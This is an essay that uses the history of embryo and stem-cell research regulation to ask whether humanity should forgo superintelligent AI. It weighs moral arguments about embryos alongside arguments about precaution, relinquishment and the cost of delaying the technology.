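# Should Humanity Forgo Some Technologies? Embryonic Stem-Cell Research as a Precedent for Advanced AI

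## Embryonic stem cells and what it means to forgo a technology

To forgo a technology is to choose not to develop or use it, for a set time or indefinitely, when one could. The term does not cover technologies abandoned because they failed or found no buyers. Restrictions on human embryo research are a long-running example. Biologists learned to fertilise human eggs outside the body in the late 1960s, and to grow stem cells from the resulting embryos in 1998. Governments made rules for this work even though their citizens disagreed about its morality. The rules included limits on how many days an embryo could be grown in the laboratory, refusals of public funding, licensing requirements and a few outright bans. A settlement is a set of rules that people can live under while they continue to disagree, and some of these settlements have lasted for decades.

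This history is now relevant to AI. More than 71,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence, or AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some people in the industry reply that superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone decides, so the only task left is to make it safe. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, rejected that view in November 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and called the belief in inevitability lazy thinking.

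Whether Wang is right depends partly on whether humanity has ever decided not to build something it could build. The embryo dispute bears directly on that historical question. It also bears on whether humanity should forgo the most advanced AI, but only so far as an embryo in a dish and a model in a data centre are alike in the ways that matter. Judging that requires knowing what researchers do to embryos and why.

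### The first two weeks of an embryo

Development begins at fertilisation, when a sperm and an egg fuse into a single cell, the zygote. The zygote divides repeatedly to form a compact cluster. At the earliest stages, each cell in the cluster can still become any part of the embryo or its supporting tissues, including the placenta, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025). The cells then begin to specialise, and by about day five they form a hollow ball, the blastocyst. It has 200 to 250 cells, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Stem Cell Research*, and most of them belong to the outer layer, which will form much of the placenta. The body will grow from a clump of 30 to 34 cells inside the ball, called the inner cell mass.

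Stem-cell researchers want that clump because its cells are pluripotent, meaning they can turn into any cell type of the body. To reach them, a researcher strips off the outer layer and takes the ball apart. The inner cells survive in a dish and multiply, but the embryo can no longer develop. Destroying the embryo is an unavoidable step in the procedure, and it is the step that people who believe a five-day embryo has a right to life object to most.

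In a pregnancy, the blastocyst would have reached the womb by this point. Around day six or seven, it attaches to the lining and burrows in. This stage is much harder to imitate in a laboratory. A few teams have kept human embryos alive to day 12 or 13, but without maternal tissue and without reproducing every feature of normal growth.

At about day 14, a groove called the primitive streak appears on the embryo. It gives the embryo its symmetry and marks the start of the body plan, as a single layer of cells becomes three layers that each form different organs. Until day 14 or 15, an embryo can also still split into identical twins, so some philosophers doubt that a single human individual exists before then. Most countries that permit embryo research, including Britain, have a 14-day rule, which requires scientists to stop growing an embryo at this point.

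Most of the embryos in laboratories come from fertility clinics. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces more embryos than a patient needs. Patients can usually store the surplus embryos, give them to another couple, donate them to research or have them discarded. In Britain, patients donated an estimated 108,000 embryos to research between 1990 and 2019. Yearly donations peaked at about 17,000 in 2004 and had fallen to 675 by 2019. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics suggests that they fell partly because scientists had moved from embryos to stem cells, and partly because donors must consent to a specific, named project. British law also lets researchers make embryos from donated eggs and sperm if they can show an exceptional need that surplus embryos cannot meet. Researchers seldom do this, and the Council's reviewers found three published British studies that used embryos made for research,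 compared with 121 that used donated ones.

The surplus matters ethically because clinics would discard many of these embryos even if no scientist used them. Supporters of the research often ask why its opponents show so little concern about those discarded embryos.

### Stem-cell lines and cloned embryos

In 1998 the American biologist James Thomson and his colleagues took cells from human blastocysts and found conditions in which they kept dividing without losing their pluripotency. Such a population of cells is called a stem-cell line. Scientists hoped to turn these cells into replacement tissue for people with Parkinson's disease, type 1 diabetes, heart disease, spinal cord injuries or failing eyesight. They also hoped to learn how a cell becomes one type rather than another.

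The line also changed the moral problem. Cells that multiply indefinitely can supply many laboratories for years from one destroyed embryo, and most scientists who work with embryonic stem cells have never taken an embryo apart. They order cells from an existing stock. A person who thinks the destruction wrong then has to decide whether the later user shares in the wrong. Legislators face a version of the same problem, since they can treat the making of new lines and the use of old ones differently. (Since 2007 scientists have also been able to reprogramme adult human cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which behave much like embryonic ones and involve no embryo.)

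Cloning offers another source of embryos. In nuclear transfer, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with that of an ordinary body cell, then stimulates the egg with electricity so that it starts to divide as if a sperm had fertilised it. The resulting embryo carries nearly all the genes of whoever gave the body cell. Stem-cell researchers could therefore start from a patient with a known mutation and watch the disease develop in a dish. Tissue grown from a patient's cloned embryo might also escape rejection by the immune system, a problem that surplus IVF embryos can't solve because they are not genetically varied enough. Critics worried about where researchers would find the thousands of eggs they needed, and about the women who would supply them.

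They also worried that perfecting cloning for research would go much of the way towards cloning a child, a concern that bears on every later attempt to draw a line. Both begin with the same steps and diverge only at the blastocyst, which a researcher takes apart for its cells and a fertility doctor would place in a womb. A legislature that wants no cloned children can forbid the transfer to the womb and leave the research alone, or it can forgo much more by forbidding the creation of cloned embryos, which would end the research too.

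### Ways of saying no

A refusal can therefore apply to research, which finds out how something works; to development, which turns that knowledge into a working technology; or to use. It can be absolute or have many exceptions. The forms below are listed roughly from most to least restrictive.

| Form | What it stops | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban, with no end date and no stated way out | Development, use or both, depending on the wording | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons |
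| Conditional prohibition, a ban that names the conditions for lifting it | Development, and with it use | The Future of Life Institute's proposal on superintelligence |
| Moratorium, a halt meant for review after a set time or when stated conditions are met | Often research | In 1974 molecular biologists put off certain gene-splicing experiments until a conference could weigh the risks |
| Time or scope limit | Research past a given point or outside given purposes | British scientists may not grow an embryo beyond 14 days |
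| Refusal of public money | Nothing by law, though research that relies on the state may stall | Since 1996 the US Congress has barred federal health funds from research that destroys embryos |
| Licensing | Research, development or use without a permit | Britain's fertility regulator must approve any project on live human embryos |

Actual laws combine these forms. Britain has required a licence for embryo research since 1990. Applicants must show a specific purpose, a clear end point and records that an auditor can check, and the work must serve at least one of eight listed aims, which include treating infertility and understanding miscarriage. Research must stop at 14 days, or when the primitive streak appears if that is sooner, and growing an embryo past 14 days carries up to ten years in prison. The law also bans anyone from transferring to a woman an embryo created or used in research.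 Britain has thus forgone pregnancies from research embryos, and research on embryos older than two weeks, while continuing research on younger ones, with eighteen projects currently licensed.

The conditional prohibition is the hardest of the six to place, and it matters most for AI. The Institute's statement, launched in October 2025, would keep the ban until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. If either condition is never met, the ban is effectively permanent. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes one signatory who disagrees, the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He denies that it is a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On that reading, it is close to licensing,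 which allows a technology to go ahead once it is shown to be safe. But Russell's description covers only the first condition. The second would let the public reject a superintelligence that every expert thought safe, which ordinary safety rules do not allow.

Politicians and executives often conflate these forms. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, asked Congress in November 2026 to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", as reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She was asking for a moratorium on advanced AI development and a prohibition on superintelligence. A slowdown differs from both because it delays a technology without forgoing it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on 12 September for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up, according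 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not.

### Superintelligence, and why the question is pressing

The definition of superintelligence is demanding, but small changes in wording affect which systems meet it. The statement concerns systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's press release for the same campaign uses the phrase "most cognitive tasks" and omits "significantly". A system that narrowly beat every human at two thirds of cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would meet only the press release's definition. No publicly known system meets the statement's stricter one. Although a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude model proved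 the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as ETV Bharat reported, AI agents still fail at many research jobs that would take a person an afternoon.

AI agents fail less often each month, including at the work of building better AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The results are uneven (79% for monitoring training runs, 25% for writing the code that serves finished models), and OpenAI describes humans as still central. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that its models' benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up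 to AI itself, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and a sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Still, even the bottom of METR's range would leave lawmakers less time than they are used to. Britain took twelve years to get from the first IVF birth to a binding law on embryo research, whereas Wang expects the choices of the next twelve months to set the course for superintelligence.

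## Reasons for giving up a technology: wrongness and danger

People who want to forgo a technology usually argue either that it is wrong or that it is dangerous. If it is wrong, its benefits don't justify it, so the argument supports a permanent ban. The argument from danger is that the consequences may be too bad or too hard to reverse. That argument weakens as the technology becomes safer, so it supports a moratorium or a conditional prohibition.

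Wrongness and danger are easy to confuse as reasons for giving up a technology, because the same people often hold both. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, the bioethicist Leon Kass (1998) describes a case where they can be told apart. To produce Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, British scientists transferred 277 nuclei into sheep eggs and got one live lamb. In 1997 a commission advising President Clinton concluded that trying to clone a human was unacceptable "at this time" and recommended outlawing it for three to five years. The commission was mainly judging the danger, since someone who thought cloning a child wrong in itself would not have proposed a temporary ban.

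### Repugnance and dignity

Kass opposed cloning people for reasons that better technique could not remove. He began with the revulsion that most people felt at the idea. He granted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thought that in crucial cases it is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". His examples included the horror people feel at eating human flesh and at incest between father and daughter, even with consent. Few people can fully explain this horror, and hardly anyone thinks it suspect as a result. Kass concluded that the burden of proof lies on whoever wants to dismiss a widespread revulsion as timidity or superstition.

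The standard objection is that people feel the same revulsion at things that are only unfamiliar. Interracial marriage once disgusted many people, and they were wrong. Kass's own essay lists IVF and surrogate pregnancy among the practices that society has got used to, and assisted reproduction accounts for over 1% of American births, according to the university course notes *Leon Kass, The Wisdom of Repugnance (1997)*. Some test is therefore needed to separate wise revulsion from prejudice, and once there is one, the revulsion itself adds little. At most, strong and widespread revulsion is a reason to stop and look for a wrong that might explain it, which would justify a moratorium but hardly a permanent ban.

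Kass tried to identify what is wrong with cloning, and much of what he found belongs to the argument from dignity, which holds that nobody may treat a human being merely as a tool or a product. Parents who clone choose a genetic make-up that someone has already lived with, and Kass thought this turned having a child into manufacture. He called the separation of procreation from sex, love and intimacy "inherently dehumanizing, no matter how good the product". The New Atlantis' *The Case Against Cloning-for-Biomedical-Research* applies the argument to research cloning. It holds that an embryo is a human being, and that a scientist who creates one to take it apart is therefore using a person as raw material.

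Defenders of cloning reply that dignity adds nothing to the requirements of consent and avoiding bodily harm. If the person cloned agrees and the child is healthy, they think nobody has a complaint. It is also unclear how cloning could harm the child, since she would not otherwise have existed. Kass answered that parents can wrong a child in conceiving her, for instance by passing on the AIDS virus. That is plausible, but the example only covers children who will be ill, and his case against cloning has to cover healthy ones too. The dignity argument against embryo research depends on the premise that a five-day embryo has the dignity of a person, which is what the two sides dispute.

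### Jonas and the case for precaution

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a very general argument from danger. He argued that modern technology can alter the whole biosphere and the lives of people in the distant future, and that our ability to predict such effects lags behind our ability to cause them. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1980) therefore proposed a new moral rule, that people should act only in ways compatible with the continuation of genuine human life. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he added that a pessimistic forecast should prevail over an optimistic one when so much is at stake. He compared acting under uncertainty to betting, and held that nobody may bet the existence of humanity. The book greatly influenced the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a grave or irreversible harm before scientists have proved that it will happen.

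Nuclear weapons make the premise about scale hard to deny, but it applies to few technologies, and Jonas's rule gives no reason to forgo the others. The premise about ignorance also applies to decisions to forgo a technology, since nobody can foresee everything the technology would have done.

The duty to keep humanity going is hard to defend. Jonas conceded that a generation could sacrifice the future for its own sake without contradicting itself, and that the duty's ultimate grounding "can only be metaphysical". The dissertation *On the Outcry of Mute Things* finds his proof untenable but argues that the duty can be established another way.

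Most critics object to giving priority to the bad forecast, because every course of action has one. A society that refuses a technology may later face a plague that the technology would have stopped. A defender can restrict the rule to disasters that are both universal and irreversible, but the rule still needs some estimate of probability. For example, physicists have studied whether a particle accelerator could convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter, and they put the chance close to zero. A rule that ignored probabilities would have ruled out their experiments anyway.

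A warning that prevents a disaster also leaves little evidence that it was needed. In a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, Jonas wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", and he thought it unjust to mock alarmists afterwards because things had turned out well. He had a point, but the same defense can be made of false alarms.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

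In a 2000 essay in *Wired*, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, applied this kind of reasoning to genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms). He called forgoing them "relinquishment."

Joy's argument starts from the possibility that engineered microbes, molecule-sized machines and intelligent robots might all copy themselves, so that a single accident or attack could keep spreading. Atomic bombs require rare materials and large facilities, but Joy thought that knowledge alone might be enough to cause mass destruction with these technologies. He also noted that companies would be developing them for profit. He expected defences to come too late or bring dangers of their own. For example, a nanotechnological "immune system" might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect. He concluded that the only realistic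 course was to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Some of his premises have held up better than others. He expected the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom, within about 20 years, but nobody has built one yet. Engineered pathogens remain a concern. His premise about knowledge is too strong, because a published recipe does not give people the skill or equipment to follow it, at least at first.

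The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, disputed the premise about defences. He observed that computer viruses also copy themselves, and that the damage they do is less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit people get from computers. The comparison is weak, since developers improve antivirus software by studying attacks, and a society may not survive the first attack by a lethal replicator. Kurzweil expected people to respond far more intensely to a lethal threat, but even an intense response would not help if it came after such an attack.

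He argued more persuasively against Joy's conclusion. He said that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it continues a trend towards smaller parts across all of industry. Medicine draws on the same research as the weapons. He still accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule that engineers should never build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. He and Joy therefore disagreed mainly about how much to forgo.

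Joy observed that a ban becomes harder to verify the more the forbidden work resembles permitted work. A ban on a whole field is comparatively easy to check, but it gives up everything useful in the field. Kurzweil's narrow rule would preserve most of that useful work, but an inspector would have to tell a forbidden machine from a very similar legal one.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and cannot put back a ball it has drawn.

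Nick Bostrom's main example of a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make with glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew that before doing the physics. Other black balls might give an advantage to whichever state struck first, or give billions of people an incentive to do small things that are ruinous in total. A technology could also have a hidden danger. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

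The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require cooperation between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Civilisation counts as devastated if at least 15% of the world's people die or world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

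The first premise, that the urn holds a black ball and humanity will eventually draw it, is the hardest to test. A run of good draws is consistent with both luck and an urn that has no black balls. A real invention also has no fixed colour, since its danger depends on what defences exist when it arrives. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim to have proved it true.

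The second premise is that ordinary precautions would fail. They plainly would with the easy bomb, because other physicists would rediscover the secret and nobody can confiscate all the world's glass. But the easy bomb is assumed to need only common ingredients. Where the ingredients are scarce, controls can work for a long time. Seventy-three years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons.

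The last premise is that civilisation can escape by leaving the default condition, but the means of escape may be as frightening as the danger. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that software monitors constantly, at perhaps $140 per person per year. He says he has almost entirely set aside the drawbacks of such policing and of strong global governance. One drawback is that a tyranny with those tools could itself be a permanent catastrophe.

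The hypothesis is therefore a weak argument for forgoing technology in general. Bostrom calls general relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising", since stopping all invention would be nearly impossible and the resulting stagnation would be a catastrophe. He does think it sensible to forgo particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which would make bombs easier to build and nuclear power only slightly cheaper.

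### Developing protective technologies first

Bostrom's more modest proposal is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, which he calls differential technological development. This makes sense even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, because the order of arrival still matters. For example, inventing cheap machines for synthesising DNA would be safer if the world could already detect outbreaks early.

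The policy requires people to predict how harmful a technology will be before they develop it. Bostrom allows for this by giving the balls in his urn textures that hint at their colours. The policy also fails where defence is permanently harder than attack, because a head start for defence then only postpones the problem. Protection can also encourage risk-taking. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) points out that it is rational for selfish developers to take larger gambles with AI than it would be for humanity as a whole, so spreading safety techniques among them may not always reduce the risk of catastrophe.

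### What forgoing costs

One objection to forgoing technology appeals to the freedom of research. In November 1945, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, argued that a scientist must believe knowledge has intrinsic value to humanity. Freedom of research is a strong argument against censorship but a much weaker one against limits on experiments that endanger bystanders, and it gives nobody a right to public money. It does count against stopping at the research stage, as Joy wanted to do. Jonas had reached a view similar to Joy's because he doubted that people who had acquired a power would decline to use it, citing "the extreme seducibility of man by whatever power he has" (quoted in The New Atlantis).

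A more serious loss is the lives that a technology would have saved. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that governments were cancelling every bioengineered treatment because a terrorist might misuse the methods. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the same argument about AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as hoped might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building it to having risky surgery for a fatal disease, not to playing Russian roulette.

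In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more with it, which is how long they would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when x is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the assumed lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

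In Bostrom's model of a developer who can wait while safety improves, the best delay is usually a few years at most. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best wait of about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and no wait for one of 10%. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly to that point and perhaps pausing there before full deployment.

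These results leave out future generations. They also treat a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, though few would regard these as the same proposal. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he would not defend its exclusive concern with existing people as the correct moral view, and presented it as one part of a more complex view.

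Critics of forgoing technologies also fear that only the scrupulous will stop. Kurzweil thought that broad bans would push research underground and leave deadly expertise to terrorists. Bostrom lists ways a pause on AI could go wrong, including work moving to less cooperative states, secret cheating on a treaty, and exemptions for the military. The fear is reasonable, but people can keep acting on it after the facts that justified it have changed. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, because Nazi Germany might get one first, and they kept working after Germany had surrendered. Whether anyone can stop a technology that others want is a separate, historical question.

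### A break-even calculation

Suppose that a technology would save 10 million lives a year but might cause a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive. Waiting a year costs 10 million lives. If the wait also lowers the chance of catastrophe by some amount d, it saves 8 billion × d lives on average. The two balance when

d = 10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00125, or 0.125 percentage points.

Waiting a year for more safety work would, on average, save lives if the work cut the risk from 5% to 4.8%, but lead to more deaths if it cut the risk only to 4.9%.

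The formula includes only the amount by which a delay reduces the risk, but the size of the risk still determines what share of it the delay must remove. At a risk of 50%, a year's delay has to remove one four-hundredth of the danger, which sounds achievable. At 1% it has to remove an eighth. At 0.1%, a delay of a year or more would not be worthwhile even if it removed the whole risk. Each further year has to reduce the risk by another 0.125 percentage points, so delay stops being worthwhile once the easy safety work is done. A century-long ban would result in the loss of a billion lives and would have to reduce the risk by at least 12.5 percentage points.

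Other assumptions move the figure much further:

| Assumption | Reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The original example | 0.125 |
| Each person saved gains 10 years, and each victim of the catastrophe loses 40 | 0.03 |
| The technology would prevent all of today's 62 million deaths a year | 0.78 |
| The catastrophe costs 800 billion lives, counting future generations | 0.00125 |
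| Bostrom's basic timing model, with a 10% risk at launch | 2.2 |

Bostrom's threshold is high mainly because anyone who dies while waiting misses a very long life, but also because he assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. That rate matches an average of 40 remaining years, but it implies 200 million deaths a year, about three times the number he reports. With the real number, the threshold for the first year of waiting falls to roughly 0.6 points. Counting future generations makes almost any useful delay worthwhile. People who agree about the technology can therefore have thresholds for waiting that differ by a factor of more than a thousand, depending on whose lives they count and for how long.

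Every row also assumes that waiting makes the catastrophe less likely. If careful developers stop and reckless ones take their place, a delay could raise the risk, and both sides of the calculation would then favour going ahead.

None of this addresses the objection that the act is wrong in itself. Suppose that treatments made from embryonic stem cells would save 10 million lives a year with no risk of catastrophe. Under the formula, any delay is then a pure loss. An opponent who believes that researchers kill human beings to get the cells may accept every number and still object. Adding the embryos to the death toll would not capture her view, because a large enough benefit would then outweigh their deaths, and she denies that any benefit can justify killing them. She would also reject the argument that researchers may do it because others will do it anyway.

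Some people who believe in moral prohibitions allow exceptions when the stakes are enormous. They consider the size of the harms and benefits, but they cannot calculate how high the stakes must be to justify an exception. A year of safety research will not change the mind of someone who opposes stem-cell research because it destroys embryos. She might change her mind if researchers could get the same cells without destroying an embryo, or if an argument convinced her that she was mistaken about what an embryo is.

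## The argument over destroying embryos

The argument against taking stem cells from embryos has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is wrong to intentionally kill an innocent human being.
2. A human embryo is an innocent human being.
3. Taking stem cells from an embryo intentionally kills it.
4. Therefore, it is wrong to take stem cells from an embryo.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can reject the first premise and say that curing many patients would justify killing a few people. Most defenders of the research avoid this reply because it would also justify killing a healthy adult for his organs. The third premise mostly describes the procedure.

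Most of the dispute is therefore about the second premise, which combines a biological claim with a moral one. The biological claim is that an embryo is a whole human organism and not just human tissue. The moral claim is that every human organism has the same right to life as an adult. Many people accept the biological claim but reject the moral one.

### When a human organism begins

Robert George, a legal philosopher at Princeton, and the philosopher Alfonso Gómez-Lobo defended both claims in a statement attached to the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), a report to President George W. Bush. They argued that a sperm and an egg are parts of the parents' bodies and do not survive fertilisation, while the embryo is a separate organism that directs its own growth. In their view, human development is continuous from then on, and no later event, including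 implantation and birth, replaces the embryo with a new organism. An adult was therefore once an embryo, just as she was once an infant, but she was never a sperm or an egg.

Identical twins are a problem for this account. If embryo A splits into twins B and C, A can't be the same individual as both, because B and C are different individuals. So at least some people did not begin life as a zygote. George and Gómez-Lobo reply that A may still have been an individual before it split. If someone cuts a flatworm in two, each half can grow into a whole worm, but there was still one worm before the cut. The reply succeeds, though it means that an individual can cease to exist by twinning without leaving a body behind.

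Other philosophers think the early embryo is only a bundle of similar cells inside a membrane, and that these cells become a single organism at about day 16, when they specialise and start working together. Their opponents point out that by day five some cells have already formed the outer layer and others the inner cell mass, which takes some coordination. They add that if the cells were independent, each should grow into an embryo of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats how much coordination an organism needs as an open metaphysical question that facts about embryos can't settle. But the claim that the early embryo is an organism is at least plausible, and a defender of the research can accept it and still deny that the embryo has a right to life.

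### Whether every human organism has a right to life

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard who sat on the same Council, illustrated the denial with an analogy. Every oak tree was once an acorn, but it does not follow that an acorn is an oak tree, or that losing an acorn to a squirrel is as bad as losing a tree to a storm. George and Lee (2005) answer in *Acorns and Embryos* that people value oaks for their size and beauty, which is why they care as little about saplings as about acorns. People don't value each other this way. If they did, a frail child would have less right to life than a great athlete. This is a good reply to the analogy, but it leaves open what the right to life depends on.

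A right to life seems to depend on something other than being human. Readers of fables readily accept a talking pig as a person, which suggests that the right depends on having a certain kind of mind. But a six-week-old baby cannot reason, and many animals that people eat have more developed minds than she does. Some philosophers accept that killing an infant could occasionally be permissible. Others say that infants have no right to life but that adults should treat them as if they did, for the sake of the people they will become. Most people would find both positions hard to accept.

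George and Gómez-Lobo add that reasoning and self-awareness come in degrees, so if these abilities gave people their rights, cleverer people would have more rights than others. They conclude that the right to life rests on a basic natural capacity for reason, which every human being has from the beginning, even when she cannot yet use it or has temporarily lost the ability to. This explains more simply than any rival account why infants, people in reversible comas and people of very different intelligence all have the same right.

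The difficulty is in what "capacity" means. A person in a reversible coma has a brain that already holds her memories and her ability to think, whereas a blastocyst has no nerve cells. Its "capacity for reason" seems to mean only that it could become something that reasons. The point about degrees also has an answer, because rights can depend on passing a threshold. A 20-year-old and an 80-year-old have one vote each, although the 80-year-old is much further past the voting age. However, anyone who proposes a threshold for the right to life must say where it lies, and infants make that hard. A threshold based on the ability to feel would include newborns and exclude blastocysts, but it would also include mice.

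If the argument depends on potential, it has two further problems. Something that could become an X does not yet have the rights of an X, just as a pile of building materials is not yet a house. Cloning also gives almost every cell in the body a kind of potential, since a scientist could in principle clone a child from a skin cell. Nobody thinks that skin cells have a right to life. Opponents of the research reply that an embryo develops by itself unless something stops it, while a skin cell must first be turned into something else. But a frozen embryo will not become a child unless someone thaws it and a woman agrees to carry it.

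The theologian Gilbert Meilaender, another member of the Council, objected that people first decide to keep an embryo out of the womb and then cite its lack of a future as a reason for destroying it. This reasoning would be unjust if the embryo already had a claim to be carried, but whether it has one is part of the dispute.

### Fires and miscarriages

Philosophers have tested these views since the 1980s with a thought experiment about a burning fertility clinic, according to *The embryo rescue argument doesn't show that some human beings are expendable* (2017), an article by the anti-abortion group MCCL. In Sandel's version, in Harvard Magazine's *Debating the Moral Status of the Embryo* (2004), a rescuer can save either a five-year-old girl or a tray of ten embryos. Most people would save the girl, and many would do so even if the tray held a thousand embryos, which is hard to explain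 if each embryo is her equal.

George replied that the girl would feel terror and pain and the embryos would not. For the same reason, someone might save her before several dying adults in deep comas without thinking it acceptable to take those adults' organs. Secular Pro-Life describes a rescuer who must choose between five people who are awake and six in temporary comas who will soon die of smoke inhalation even if rescued. Saving the five seems right, even though all eleven have equal worth.

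The best reply is that a person may be allowed to save one life before others without being allowed to kill for it. A father may save his daughter before ten strangers, but he may not kill a stranger to save her. The fire case therefore cannot show that researchers may destroy embryos. It still gives some evidence against equal status, because the case can be changed to rule out other explanations for saving the girl. Most people would probably still save her even if she were unconscious and women were waiting to carry all ten embryos. Someone who believes in equal status has to call this intuition a prejudice against human beings who look unfamiliar, which is possible, since people have had such prejudices before.

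Miscarriage raises a similar doubt. Around half of all embryos fail to implant or die early in pregnancy. Daniel Foster, a physician on the Council, calculated that if one embryo dies for every live birth, about 360,000 a day, more than 130 million die naturally each year. That is over twice the number of people who die after birth. If each of those embryos was a person, early miscarriage is the world's largest cause of death, but even people who believe embryos are persons seldom call for a campaign against it.

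George and Lee respond that many of these losses follow defective fertilisations that never produced an embryo, and that people grieve less for someone they never met. In their statement for the President's Council on Bioethics, George and Gómez-Lobo add that high infant mortality does not justify killing infants, which refutes the argument that researchers may do whatever nature does. The replies are reasonable, but they do not explain the lack of alarm, because a country in which half of all infants died would treat the deaths as an emergency.

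### Status that grows by degrees

Many people think an embryo is neither a person nor a mere thing. On the gradualist view, a newly fertilised egg has little or no moral status and gains more as it develops. Sandel compares an embryo to an ancient sequoia. A hiker who carves his initials in the trunk disrespects the tree, even though it is not a person. But people can respect a forest and still fell some of its trees for a serious purpose. By that standard, scientists may destroy embryos to find cures for grave diseases but not to test cosmetics.

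This view fits how people behave better than either extreme does. Parents usually mourn a late miscarriage more than an early one, and IVF patients who donate embryos to research often feel that the embryos are more than leftovers. But the view is vague about what respect requires. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor on the Council, observed that people rarely agreed on what it means to treat embryos with special respect. If scientists may destroy embryos whenever the research is useful enough, a critic can fairly ask what difference the respect makes.

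George also objects that development is continuous, so there is no stage at which an embryo suddenly begins to matter. A gradualist can accept this and still hold that early and late stages differ morally, just as day differs from night without a sharp boundary between them. But any legal limit, including the 14-day rule, will then be partly a matter of choice.

### Surplus embryos and the claim that nothing is lost

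Some people give embryos a high moral status but would still allow research on those that clinics will never use. Outka (2002), in *The Ethics of Stem Cell Research*, defends this position from within Christian ethics. He borrows a principle from the theologian Paul Ramsey, who allowed an exception to the ban on killing the innocent when the victim will die in any case and killing her will save another innocent person. Ramsey had in mind cases where two lives are in conflict and nobody can save both. Outka extends the exception to embryos that will otherwise be discarded or stay frozen for ever, where the people to be saved are patients with diseases such as Parkinson's.

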